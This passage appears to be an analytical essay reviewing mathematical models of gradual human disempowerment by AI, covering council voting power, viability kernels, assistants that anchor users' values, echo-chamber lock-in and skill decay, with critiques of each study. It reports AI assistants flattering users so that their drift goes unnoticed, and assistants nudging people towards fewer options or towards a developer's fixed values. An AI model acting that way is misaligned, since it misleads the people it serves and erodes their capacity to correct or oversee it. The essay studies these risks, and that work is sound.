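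Counting coalitions treats the two AI members as separate voters, but if they are copies of one model, they may always vote the same way. If they do, the minimal coalitions are the 5 all-human groups of four and the 10 groups that contain two humans and both AIs. The all-human share rises from 5 in 35 to 5 in 15, which looks like an improvement for the humans.

In fact, the humans have lost power. A voter is pivotal when changing that vote would change the result. If each human, and each AI or pair of AIs voting as one, is equally likely to vote yes or no, each human on the original council was pivotal 37.5% of the time. Adding two independent AIs lowers this to about 31%. If the two AIs vote as one, it falls to 25%, while the pair is pivotal 62.5% of the time.

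| Council | Minimal coalitions | All-human coalitions | Chance that one human is pivotal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five humans | 10 | 10 | 37.5% |
| Five humans and two independent AIs | 35 | 5 | 31% |
| Five humans and two AIs voting as one | 15 | 5 | 25% |

This count leaves out an AI adviser with no vote, even if every councillor follows its advice. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines a measure of disempowerment for one person and one adviser. It takes the value the person could have achieved alone, judged by her original goals, and subtracts the value she can expect under the adviser's influence. If she could have reached 8 alone and can now expect 6, her disempowerment is 2.

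Using her original goals prevents the adviser from improving the score by lowering her ambitions. But the index gives credit for a benevolent adviser, so someone who depends completely on good advice could still score zero, like the tenant with the kind landlord. The paper therefore also calculates how far she can still achieve those goals through her own choices. It leaves for future work the case in which the adviser changes what she wants.

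RAND suggests measures that an organisation could track, such as how often staff override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI handles. The override rate is hard to interpret because a fall from 10% to 2% could mean that staff have stopped checking or that the system is making fewer mistakes. The organisation could find out by inserting some faulty recommendations and counting how many the staff catch. RAND is also developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models affect human decision-making.

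Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions where the stakes are high. If every decision on the seven-member council needed at least three human votes, two humans and both AIs could not pass anything by themselves, but they could still block. Three humans who wanted to take away the AIs' votes would be one vote short of the four they needed, although three were enough before the AIs joined. To keep the change reversible, the council would also need a rule that a majority of its human members could always remove the AIs.

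Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegating to AI does not by itself permanently disempower people, since they may still be able to replace the systems or revise the arrangement. Disempowerment becomes permanent only when there is no realistic way left to restore human influence. To find out whether there is still a way, a modeller needs to know which states a society can reach from its present one.

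### Viability theory

The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin and his collaborators developed viability theory to study whether a system can stay within given limits. Its central concept is the viability kernel. If *K* is the set of states within those limits, the viability kernel of *K* is the set of states from which at least one path stays in *K* forever.

When there are finitely many states, a simple algorithm finds the kernel:

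1. Start with all the acceptable states.
2. Remove every state from which all available moves lead outside the current set.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

Suppose the town's housing system can be in one of five states. Each year the town must make one of the moves listed in the table, and it can stay in its current state only where the table lists "stay". A state is acceptable if households can choose between at least two districts.

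| State | How the town allocates homes | Districts to choose from | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Trained officers do the work | 2 | Stay, or Trial |
| Trial | AI allocates homes and officers check each case | 4 | Office or Panel |
| Panel | AI allocates homes, the officers have left, and a panel of retired officers hears appeals | 4 | Last year |
| Last year | As in Panel, but the panel is about to close | 4 | Assigned |
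| Assigned | AI gives each household a home it must accept | 1 | Stay |

The algorithm starts with Office, Trial, Panel and Last year. In the first round it removes Last year, whose only move leads out of the set to Assigned. Panel stays in this round because it leads to Last year, which was still in the set when the round began. In the second round the algorithm removes Panel, because its only move now leads outside the set. The third round removes nothing, because the town can stay in Office and can return there from Trial. The kernel is therefore Office and Trial.

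The town loses its last chance to keep households free when it moves from Trial to Panel. Someone who measured their freedom that year would find nothing wrong, because they still have the same four districts as in Trial and people still hear their appeals.

Stopping the algorithm early makes the future look safer than it is. After one round, Panel still seems safe because the modeller has checked only one move ahead. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) explains that the states from which the system can stay within the limits for a given number of steps form an upper approximation of the kernel. A cautious modeller can instead look for any group of acceptable states that the system can stay in indefinitely. Office is such a group by itself, so the modeller can know it is in the kernel without examining the town's other options.

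### Shelters, backwaters and trenches

The kernel doesn't distinguish a state that lasts by itself from one that people must work constantly to maintain. *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states* (Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues, 2016) makes this distinction in a theory intended for climate and sustainability policy. The theory separates the course a system follows if nobody intervenes from the courses that people can steer it onto. It then classifies each state by whether people can reach a desirable state from it and stay in one.

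| Region | What is possible from there |
|---|---|
| Shelter | The system stays desirable forever without steering |
| Glade | People can steer to a shelter without leaving desirable states |
| Lake | People can stay in desirable states by steering forever, or reach a shelter by passing through undesirable ones |
| Backwater | People can stay in desirable states only by continued steering, and can't reach a shelter |
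| Eddy | People can return to desirable states again and again, but can't remain in them |
| Abyss | The system may still be desirable, but it will eventually become undesirable forever |
| Trench | People can never reach a desirable state again |

Some states fall outside these seven regions, such as undesirable ones from which people can still steer to a shelter. *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) restated the scheme in terms of viability theory so that a computer could find the regions. Shelters are the viability kernel when nobody steers, and shelters, glades, lakes and backwaters together are the kernel when people may use every option.

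In the town, Office is a shelter if the officers keep working and training their successors as a matter of routine. Trial is a glade, because it turns into Panel if the council does nothing, but the council can still go back to Office. Panel and Last year are in the abyss, and Assigned is a trench.

If the council could renew the panel each year by training new members, Panel would become a backwater, where the town could keep its four districts forever but could never skip a year of training. Heitzig and colleagues give the example of a "machine world", in which humanity controls nature down to the smallest detail. People can stay in a desirable state indefinitely, but they can never stop managing, because they have changed the ecosystem irreversibly. A society that had to supervise powerful AI systems forever, with no way to do without them, would be in a similar position.

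If the town could also rebuild its old office from Assigned, Panel would become a lake. The council would then have to choose between training a new panel every year forever and accepting a period of assigned homes to get back to Office. Heitzig and colleagues call this the lake dilemma. Their example is a rapid move to a carbon-free economy that temporarily makes poorer countries worse off. Kittel and colleagues point out that in some lakes, one of the options is available only until a deadline.

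The town already faces what Heitzig and colleagues call a glade dilemma. Trial gives households four districts and Office only two, but Office is safe without any effort. A council that valued only present choice would always prefer Trial, and one that valued only safety would never leave Office. The classification identifies this conflict but doesn't determine which state the council should choose.

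### Freedom now and freedom later

Adding up freedom over time does not settle the conflict either. By the measure of choice used for the household's four districts, Office gives 1 bit of freedom a year, Panel and Last year give 2, and Assigned gives none. Going from Trial to Panel yields 2 bits a year for two years and then nothing, while going back to Office and staying there yields 1 bit a year forever. Most people would choose Office. But formulas for long-run value, including Heitzig and Potham's, usually give less weight to later years. If each year counts for 30% less than the one before, Panel has the slightly higher total.

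A 30% discount is extreme, but much smaller discounts matter when decline is slow. If Panel and its final year lasted twenty years in total instead of two, any discount above about 3.4% a year would favour the path on which households eventually lose all choice.

Viability theory avoids discounting by counting a loss in year 200 the same as a loss in year 2. Its weakness is that it divides states into acceptable and unacceptable, so much depends on where the modeller sets the threshold. If the council asked for more freedom now by requiring that households have at least three districts, it would rule out Office, the only state in which freedom lasts. The algorithm would then remove Last year, Panel and Trial in turn, leaving the kernel empty.

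Even if the kernel is empty, states can be compared by how long the system can stay within its limits from each one. *The method of characteristics revisited. A viability approach* defines the "viability core" as the states that allow the longest time. Under the stricter standard, the core is Trial, from which the town can spend three years in acceptable states. If the council can't prevent a loss, it could use the same calculation to choose a policy that delays it.

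An AI system that tries to help can also leave people free to choose now but with less freedom later. Mitelut and colleagues simulated a person choosing repeatedly among several actions, with an AI system that suggested whichever one it calculated to be most valuable. Each suggestion was a small nudge, but it also changed the value of the action, and over time the person's range of options shrank. When they had the system penalise choices that reduced future agency, the person kept a range of options. The simulation shows that small nudges can add up, but not that they do so in real life, because Mitelut and colleagues chose the rule by which suggestions change the value of actions.

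### Knowing which moves exist

The same difficulty affects every calculation in the town, since the result depends on the list of moves. Adding the yearly training of a new panel brings Panel into the kernel, and removing the return from Trial to Office takes Trial out. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) applies the same kind of algorithm to self-driving race cars. Engineers can calculate a car's possible movements from physics and test them on a track, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how a society responds to AI.

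Whether a move exists can also depend on who has a vote. Suppose three human councillors want to return from Trial to Office, while the other two and both AI members want to continue. The three could have made the move before the AIs had votes, but now they are outvoted, so Trial drops out of the kernel even though the housing system hasn't changed. Moon and Boudreaux's coalitions can help a modeller decide which moves to include. But the standard viability calculation assumes that someone will take a safe move whenever one exists, which is doubtful in the kind of political conflict Jedlička expects.

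Large models are hard to compute because researchers usually divide each variable into steps and check every combination. With 100 steps per variable, three variables give a million combinations and ten give 10²⁰. A coarser grid saves time but can lead to dangerous errors. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) warns that the usual grid methods may classify unsafe states as safe. Heitzig and colleagues worked mainly with very small models and left realistic ones for later. Kittel and colleagues tested their method on an example with three variables: atmospheric carbon, economic output and knowledge about renewable energy.

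A modeller who is unsure which moves are possible can calculate the kernel under several plausible lists of moves and look for states that appear in every result. Office stays in the kernel whether or not the town can renew the panel, and whether or not it can return from Trial. A council that doesn't know which list is right therefore still has a good reason not to dismiss its officers.

The gradual disempowerment hypothesis suggests that the council may have fewer moves available. If towns that rely more on AI are cheaper to run and draw residents and employers away, the council may be unable to afford to stay in Office or return to it. If it can do neither, every path leads to Assigned, and the kernel is empty even by the original standard. The most important question about the model is therefore whether competition removes those two moves.

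Present evidence can't answer this question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, cites early evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage people to accept AI outputs without enough scrutiny. Those findings concern individual users, but a modeller would also need to know how often organisations that had handed decisions to AI later tried to take them back, and how many succeeded.

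## Could AI assistants hold people's values in place?

People will take decisions back from AI only if they want to, and AI assistants may influence what they want. An assistant that remembers its users can fit every answer to the values they held last year. If that makes those values more comfortable to keep, millions of people may change their minds more slowly. The extreme case is value lock-in, in which people can no longer change their values, or can do so only with great difficulty.

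### A user, an assistant and a changing world

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a paper from Google DeepMind, model this process with a few equations. They represent values as numbers. Suppose that one number, on a scale from −1 to 1, describes how much Anna cares about privacy compared with convenience. The model tracks three quantities on this scale:

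- *V* is what Anna values now.
- *M* is her assistant's model of what she values.
- *E*, the environment, is the value that would serve her best in present conditions. After a wave of data thefts, *E* might move towards privacy.

At each step, the assistant moves its model part of the way towards Anna's present values, so *M* changes by λ(*V* − *M*). If the learning rate λ is 0.1, the assistant closes a tenth of the gap each time. *M* is therefore a running average of Anna's past values, with more weight on recent steps.

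Anna's own values change for four reasons. The assistant pulls her towards its model of her, by α(*M* − *V*). Learning from experience moves her by *w*(*E* − *V*). People she knows pull her towards their average, and she also changes a little at random.

Suppose Anna and her friends are at 0.5, her assistant's model of her is at 0.4, and the environment is at 0.7. With α = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05, the assistant pulls her back by 0.01 and experience moves her forward by 0.01, so she stays where she is. But the assistant's model then rises to 0.41, which weakens the pull, and she starts to move at the next step.

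Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", and admit that this use of the term may not be standard. α represents how much the assistant influences Anna by sticking to its picture of her. It doesn't affect how faithfully the assistant carries out the tasks she gives it.

The standard simulation has 1,000 pairs of users and assistants and runs for 10,000 steps. Each person has 60 values, 40 about society as a whole and 20 about a local community. The environment moves by 0.002 per step in a random direction, and in some runs it also jumps. A person scores well when her values are close to the environment. Because she also delegates tasks to the assistant, which acts on *M*, part of her score depends on how close *M* is to the environment. She uses the assistant more when *M* is close to *V*.

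### How far the user falls behind

Suppose the environment moves steadily in one direction at speed *v*. Eventually Anna and her assistant's model move at the same speed, each a fixed distance behind. The model moves by λ(*V* − *M*) per step, and this must equal *v*, so it trails Anna by *v*/λ. The assistant therefore holds her back by α*v*/λ per step. To keep up, she has to learn fast enough to cover both the movement of the environment and this drag:

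*w*(*E* − *V*) = *v* + α*v*/λ

Dividing by *w* gives her lag, *E* − *V* = (α + λ)*v*/(λ*w*).

With α = λ = 0.1, *w* = 0.05 and *v* = 0.002, the lag is 0.08, compared with 0.04 without the assistant's pull. The pull multiplies the lag by 1 + α/λ. With the same α, an assistant that updated its model completely at every step (λ = 1) would raise the lag only to 0.044, while one with a learning rate of 0.01 would raise it to 0.44.

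The distance between Anna and her assistant's model is *v*/λ, however strong the pull. So a stronger pull leaves her further behind the world without making the assistant seem any more out of date to her. At the standard settings, she would keep using it more than 99% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, because she and the assistant agree while both fall behind.

The importance of a doubled lag depends on how long a step is, which the model doesn't specify. Tomašev and colleagues regard the model as reasonable only within a generation, because nobody in it is born or dies. If a step is a day, the simulation's 10,000 steps cover 27 years, and the assistant increases Anna's lag from 20 days to 40, which seems too small a change to threaten civilisation. If a step is a month, the lag increases by 20 months, but the simulation covers more than 800 years, much longer than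 a generation.

The doubling also requires the environment to keep moving in one direction. In the standard simulation, each step has a random direction, so many steps cancel out. If we ignore other people and Anna's own random changes, her typical distance from the environment would be about 0.0085 with the pull and 0.0064 without it, an increase of only a third.

### Shocks and flattery

To see how people cope with sudden change, Tomašev and colleagues moved the environment by 0.8 all at once and counted the steps until average utility returned to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took longer when the pull was stronger, and much longer when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. In a smaller experiment, they applied a shock of 1.5 at step 30 and ended the run at step 150. People with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with α = 0.5, whom Tomašev and colleagues describe as trapped, remained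 far from the new environment and kept using their assistants.

But their appendix proves that the effects of a shock always die away if people learn at all. The figures below follow from the update rules with *w* = 0.05 and again leave out other people and random changes.

| Pull (α) | Assistant's learning rate (λ) | Steps to close half the gap | Gap left after 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 14 | under 1% |
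| 0.1 | 0.1 | 25 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 80 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 27 | 5% |

The smaller experiment stopped 120 steps after the shock, when strongly influenced people would still have more than a third of the gap to close. After 500 steps, they would have about 2% of it left. A long delay can do real harm, but it isn't lock-in. In Friedkin and Johnsen's older model of opinions, people stay partly tied to their first opinion forever, whereas Anna's anchor moves with her and so can only slow her down.

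Two extensions of the model come closer to real lock-in. In one, the assistant also filters what Anna learns about the world, shifting it toward what she already believes. If half of what she learns comes through this filter, her lag under steady change rises from 0.08 to 0.18. As the filtered share approaches 100%, the lag grows without limit.

In the other, the developer builds a fixed set of values into the assistant. Suppose the value that suits Anna's environment is 1, the developer's value is 0, and the assistant's model moves towards Anna's value and the developer's at the same rate of 0.1. With the standard pull, Anna's value settles at 0.5, however long she keeps learning from experience.

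Tomašev and colleagues also examine sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter and agree with their users. In their model, sycophancy hides the gap between a user's values and the assistant's picture of those values. If that gap were 0.5, Anna would normally use the assistant 29% of the time. If flattery hid nine-tenths of the gap's effect, she would use it 88% of the time, so more of her tasks would depend on an outdated picture of her.

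However, flattery has no effect on her values in this model, because the assistant's pull on them doesn't depend on how much she uses it. Tomašev and colleagues start with a general rule in which the pull does depend on use, but they remove that dependence for simplicity. As a result, someone who gives up the assistant entirely still feels its full pull. To test whether people could escape by giving it up, a modeller would have to restore the dependence.

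### From one person to a society

Social influence can make groups more alike even when their circumstances differ. Suppose that, on some scale, one group would do best at 1 and another at −1. If contact between the groups and learning from experience have equal weight, the groups settle at about 0.33 and −0.33. If contact has much more weight, both groups end up near 0, which suits neither. Tomašev and colleagues call this normative mode collapse.

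Personal assistants do not contribute to this result. When the environment stays constant, each assistant's model eventually comes to match its user, and the pull disappears. Until then, the pull slows every change, including the loss of diversity. Assistants reduce diversity only in the extensions, where they carry a developer's values or learn from one another. In one simulation, two people had no contact but their assistants learned from each other, and the assistants' models came to resemble each other more than their users.

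Institutions also respond to what people value. When Tomašev and colleagues let the environment follow the population's average values, slow change in people's values slowed change in the environment too, an effect they call double stagnation. If institutions respond at a rate of 0.05, society changes at half the speed that outside pressures alone would produce. The assistants' pull reduces this from half to a third.

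This doesn't count as a loss in the model's scoring, because a society can score better by changing less. Anna's lag behind the environment is now only 0.027, compared with 0.08 when institutions ignored people, because the environment now changes more slowly.

### How much follows from the assumptions?

Tomašev and colleagues prove that under steady change, the combined error of user and assistant always increases with α. This is close to an assumption, because *M* contains only Anna's past and the assistant can only pull her towards *M*. But the equations also show that the damage depends on the ratio of α to λ, and that Anna's trust doesn't fall as the pull gets stronger.

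The experiments they cite as evidence of AI influence mostly concern persuasion. In one, writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. In another, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters 64.4% of the time when it had basic information about the person it was addressing. In a third, short conversations with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. These results show that AI can change people's views, but not that it keeps those views from changing.

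Suppose the assistant also helps Anna learn, raising her rate of learning *w* by *b*. Her lag becomes (1 + α/λ)*v*/(*w* + *b*). At the standard settings, an assistant that doubles her rate of learning cancels the effect of its own pull, and her lag returns to 0.04. One that triples it reduces her lag to 0.027, so she keeps up better than she would alone. Whether assistants slow people down therefore depends on the sizes of α and *b*, which is an empirical question. The basic model sets *b* to zero.

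The other large assumption is that each environment has a best set of values. Tomašev and colleagues say they don't mean this as an ethical claim, and they acknowledge that the model has no way to separate good change from bad. If a government began to reward people for informing on their neighbours, *E* would move towards informing. Someone whose assistant kept reminding her of her old loyalties would score badly, even though the assistant would be protecting her.

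The same assumption weakens their proposed remedy, adaptive alignment, in which the assistant relaxes its pull when its user is far from the environment. In a simulated shock, this released people much sooner than a fixed α of 0.8. The assistant also had to learn faster during the change, because otherwise its outdated model pulled people back once they had adapted. But an assistant can't apply this rule without knowing where its user's values ought to be. Tomašev and colleagues suggest approximating this with other signals, but whoever chose those signals would have a lot of influence over everyone's values.

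### Learning from one shared assistant

People's views may also become less diverse because they all consult the same AI. Qiu, He and colleagues argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) that language models learn beliefs from people, repeat them, and then learn them again from the people they have influenced. In each cycle, people mistake the repetition of their own opinions for independent support.

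In their mathematical model, *N* − 1 people and one AI estimate an unknown number. At every step, each person makes a new, imprecise measurement and combines it with the AI's estimate, which is itself a combination of everyone's current estimates. Let *p* be the weight the AI gives to each person's confidence, and *q* the weight people give to the AI's, where a weight of 1 means counting it as much as one's own. Everyone eventually finds the true value if (*N* − 1)*pq* is at most 1, but becomes certain of a wrong value if it is greater than 1. With 100 people, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough to make everyone certain of a wrong value.

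The threshold exists because real evidence adds to confidence at a steady rate, while the echo multiplies it. Above the threshold, confidence grows exponentially and soon outweighs any new measurement, so the errors in the first few measurements become permanent. In sets of 15 simulated runs, Qiu and colleagues found that groups reached the truth at 0.9 but settled on a false value in every run at 1.1.

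This is lock-in in the strict sense, but it depends on how the AI combines opinions and on nobody ever working out that the AI is repeating what they told it. If the AI averages people's confidence instead of adding it up, each person's weight is 1/(*N* − 1), and the group passes the threshold only if people trust the AI more than themselves. The theorem shows only that the final belief will not be exactly right. The error might be very small, especially if many people took part in the first rounds.

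Qiu and colleagues then ran a simulation with 100 characters played by GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model. The characters held opinions taken from Reddit debates on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an "authority", played by the same model, whose views were based on theirs. On all four topics, opinions clustered near one end of the scale. But the researchers had told the characters how far to trust the authority, and gave them no new evidence about the topics. The simulation shows that this kind of loop can produce agreement among copies of one model, but it is weak evidence about how people would behave.

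Their real-world data came from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They extracted the concepts that users mentioned, arranged them in a tree, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. Diversity fell over time among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5.

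Qiu and colleagues tested whether the trend in diversity bent when a new version of the assistant was released. Most other influences on users change gradually, so a sudden bend at that point suggests that the new version caused it. The trend bent downward at all three updates they could test, though the result for the last one was weaker on some other measures. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of diversity showed a decline associated with updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the decline in the main measure fell just short of significance.

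Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. An updated model might be better at certain tasks, so people use it for those tasks more often. The concepts people mention are also a poor guide to what they believe, since someone can keep discussing religion after losing her faith. If AI did reduce diversity, that would support the idea of a shared echo but not the personal anchor of Tomašev and colleagues, which by itself slows the loss of diversity.

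### Could real conversations calibrate these models?

*Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 study, is a more direct source. It covers 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week of December 2025. The researchers had language models rate each conversation for three risks: that the AI could distort the user's beliefs about reality, that the user was handing over moral judgements, and that the user was handing over decisions or actions that should express their own values.

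The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in only 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. The main cause of distorted beliefs was flattering agreement, and outright fabrication was rare. On moral questions, users typically asked the assistant to judge someone in their lives or their own conduct, and they seldom disputed the answer.

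These rates could help a modeller decide where assistants are likely to have influence. A model with a single α for all 60 values is probably wrong, since people ask for moral guidance about their partners far more than about their code. The study also supports the idea that users are poor at noticing problems. Users gave above-average approval to conversations with moderate or severe risks and to those in which they had apparently adopted false beliefs. Approval was lower where they had acted against their own values, often with signs of regret. Under the trust rule in the model of Tomašev and colleagues, people can see how far an assistant has drifted from them unless it flatters them. This evidence suggests that the standard version should include flattery.

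But researchers can't estimate α from the study, because it examined each conversation separately. They would have to follow the same people's values over months. The study found clear signs that people had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and had taken regretted or otherwise inauthentic actions in 0.018%. It found no clear case of someone adopting a moral judgement that wasn't their own, but this would rarely be visible in a single conversation. The ratings are also rough. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels.

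The researchers examined over 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe risks rose, particularly from the middle of 2025. They couldn't tell whether this was because the assistant had changed, users had come to trust it more, or different people were sending ratings.

Researchers could get better evidence by randomly switching an assistant's memory on or off for volunteers and surveying their values every month. If volunteers whose assistant had memory changed their views more slowly after a major event, the difference would give an estimate of how strongly the memory holds values in place. Qiu and colleagues also call for randomised trials, and point out that the companies that run chatbots are best placed to carry them out.

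### The freedom to change one's mind

None of these three studies measures freedom. Tomašev and colleagues measure how well people's values fit their circumstances, so a government that forced everyone to adapt at once would get a perfect score. Qiu and colleagues measure diversity, but diversity can fall because people have freely persuaded one another, or stay high because people are stuck with different views. *Who's in Charge?* comes closest because it examines whether people see their situation accurately and act on their own values. But its definition covers what happens to a person, not what they are able to do, so a prisoner who understood his situation and acted on his values within it would count as fully empowered.

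The model of Tomašev and colleagues can be applied to freedom by replacing *E*, the values that suit the environment, with *G*, a set of values that Anna has decided she would like to hold. The figures in the table then show how quickly she moves towards those values. At the standard settings she gets halfway in 14 steps on her own, or 25 with an assistant that pulls her towards her past. If the assistant pulled her towards *G* with the same strength, she would get halfway in about 4. The assistant would have to ask her what *G* was, and she might later wish she had chosen differently, which raises the philosophical problem of which of a person's changing values should count.

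A modeller could repeat the calculation for many possible choices of *G*, much as Heitzig and Potham consider many possible goals, and count how many Anna could reach. She could eventually reach all of them with an assistant that only remembers her past, but one that carries a developer's fixed values would leave her halfway to any goal that differed from the developer's. By this measure, fixed values built into a widely used assistant threaten freedom more than a long memory does.

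## Could people lose skills and control beyond recovery?

People who want to take decisions back from AI also need the skill to make them. If the town's housing officers leave every case to an AI system for ten years, they may no longer know how to allocate a home. Several mathematical models from 2026 suggest that such losses could become permanent. The engineers Park, Kim and Han (2026) make the boldest claim in *The enrichment paradox*, concluding that human skill collapses abruptly once AI is about 85% as capable as people.

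### Two equations for skill and delegation

The model tracks human capability, *H*, and the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, *D*. Both run from 0 to 1. Capability changes at the rate

d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

The first part describes learning. People learn only from the tasks they still do themselves (1 − *D*), build on what they already know (*H* + ε), and improve more slowly as they approach mastery (1 − *H*). The small constant ε, set at 0.01, lets someone with no skill start learning again. The second part describes forgetting, which is faster when people delegate more. The rates of learning and forgetting are α and β.

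Delegation changes at the rate

d*D*/d*t* = *D*(1 − *D*)[γ(*K* − *H*) + δ*D*]

Here *K* is the AI's capability, on the same scale as *H*. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and γ sets how strongly they respond. They also copy one another, and δ sets how strongly they do so. The factor *D*(1 − *D*) keeps the share between 0 and 1.

In the standard settings, α is 0.05, β is 0.03, and γ and δ are both 0.5. Delegation then grows whenever *K* + *D* is greater than *H*. Suppose *K* is 0.85, and the officers start with a capability of 0.97 and delegate 5% of cases. The sum is 0.90, which is less than 0.97, so they take work back, get more practice and end up fully skilled. If they start with a capability of 0.8 and delegate 10%, the sum is 0.95, which is more than 0.8, so they delegate more, practise less and fall further behind the AI, until they have no skill and delegate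 everything. Both outcomes are stable, and the boundary between them passes through a tipping point at about *H* = 0.94 and *D* = 0.09.

### The simulated collapse

Park and colleagues also built an agent-based version with 100 people who vary at random. They ran it for 200 steps, 50 times at each level of AI capability, with the AI unavailable 5% of the time.

| AI capability (*K*) | Average human capability at the end |
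|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

The name "enrichment paradox" comes from ecology, where a richer food supply for prey can destabilise the populations of both predators and prey. Here, better AI destabilises human skill, and AI failures protect it because people then have to do the work themselves. At *K* = 0.9, average capability is 0.127 if the AI never fails and 0.346 if it fails a quarter of the time.

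One objection is that people can use the time they save to get better at something else. Park and colleagues tested this with two skills. When people put all the time freed from one skill into the other, their total capability rose slightly above its starting level, but both skills collapsed once the AI became good at them.

### Calibration from four fields

To set the forgetting rate β, Park and colleagues used four studies of people who had relied on a tool.

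| Field | Finding | Exposure | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Students with unrestricted GPT-4 scored 17% lower than a control group on an exam without it | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Colonoscopy | Doctors' detection rate for adenomas, a type of growth, was 21% lower once the AI was gone | 12 weeks | 0.02 per week |
| Navigation | GPS use and change in spatial memory had a correlation of −0.68 | 36 months | 0.01 per month |
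| Aviation | 38% of airline pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness | 240 months | 0.002 per month |

The formula β = −ln(1 − decline)/time gives −ln(0.79)/12 ≈ 0.02 for the doctors. Any decline would give a value of β, so these studies cannot test the model, as Park and colleagues concede.

The estimated declines are also doubtful. Park and colleagues treat a correlation of −0.68 as a decline of about 30%, but a correlation doesn't measure the size of a loss. They treat the share of pilots who failed as the average loss of skill, assuming that nearly all the pilots would once have passed. They also say the four rates span a factor of 25, but this compares a rate per month with a rate per session. Per month, the doctors' rate is about 40 times the pilots'.

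The students with GPT-4 in the education result may have learned less rather than forgotten what they knew, because the experiment compared two groups. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which involved nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students. GPT-4 raised practice scores by about 48%, but the students who used it then scored lower on the exam than those who hadn't. A version with guardrails raised practice scores even more and left no significant gap on the exam.

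Jolakoski and colleagues also review the wider evidence and find nothing that establishes a lasting decline after people stop using AI. In one experiment, 54 adults wrote essays in three sessions over four months. Those who used a language model were worse at quoting their own essays immediately afterwards, and their brain activity was less connected while they wrote. Only 18 returned for a fourth session, in which they switched conditions.

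### School test scores in 15 countries

The main empirical test in *The enrichment paradox* uses PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. Park and colleagues fitted the first equation to maths scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption in each country as *D*. With only three parameters, the equation accounts for 94.6% of the variation in 102 scores.

Internet adoption is a poor measure of delegation, because a student with a phone may use it to copy answers, watch a lesson or chat with friends. The fit also omits the second equation and AI capability, so it provides no evidence about a threshold.

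The starting scores probably explain much of the fit. The equation describes only how capability changes, so the model needs a starting value for each country. Park and colleagues don't say where these values come from, and none of their three parameters (α, β and a factor that converts capability into PISA points) is a starting value. The model therefore seems to take each country's starting value from its first score. If countries differ from one another much more than each one changes, a model that starts every country at the right score will fit well even if it is wrong about the changes.

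One of the rival models in the paper supports this explanation. It gives each country its own starting level and makes all of them decline at the same percentage rate, with no information about the internet. It accounts for 96.1% of the variation, more than Park and colleagues' own model. They prefer theirs because it has 3 parameters and the rival has 16. On a standard score that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, their model gets 521 and the rival gets 547. But if the 15 starting scores in their model also count as parameters, its score rises to about 590, though refitting those starting scores could lower it.

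New results allow a rough check of the equation. Qazinform's *PISA 2025* reports that the OECD average in maths fell by 9 points between 2022 and 2025, to 463. If the fitted rates are yearly, the equation predicts a fall of about 5 points with 95% of people online, and less than 6 even with complete delegation. A straight line through the 2003 and 2022 averages predicts about 4. Both underestimated the fall, and the equation did little better than the line. Internet adoption alone can't explain why reading fell by about 14 points over the same three years while science barely changed.

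Researchers could now measure delegation more directly, by how often students use AI chatbots. In OECD countries, 46% of students use them at least weekly to help them learn, according to The Indian Express' *Math and reading scores fall to record lows*. Qazinform reports that students who didn't use chatbots for schoolwork generally did better in science, but this doesn't show that chatbots lowered anyone's score, because weaker students may be more likely to ask for help.

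### Where the threshold comes from

The 0.85 figure comes from the simulation. In the equations alone, the fully skilled state stays stable until *K* reaches 1. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to noise, which pushes some people over the boundary into dependence before the AI is as good as they are.

The threshold also depends on people's skills and habits when the AI arrives. The simulated people begin with a capability of about 0.8 and delegate about 10% of their tasks, like the officers who lost their skills in the earlier example. At *K* = 0.85, they start on the side of the boundary where the equations lead to dependence, even without noise. People who start at 0.95 and delegate 2% would keep their skills even at *K* = 0.9, because *K* + *D* is then 0.92. Park and colleagues report that the threshold stays between about 0.82 and 0.92 when they vary the settings, but those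 tests all used the same starting point.

The published equations don't reproduce the figure either. From the simulation's starting point, they tip into dependence at a *K* between 0.7 and 0.8. The likely reason is that both equations and the published steps of the simulation leave out scope, the share of tasks that AI can do, which is set to 0.7 in the simulation. This is a serious omission because Park and colleagues use scope to explain why calculators did no great harm. They argue that calculators are nearly perfect but cover only about 1% of mental tasks.

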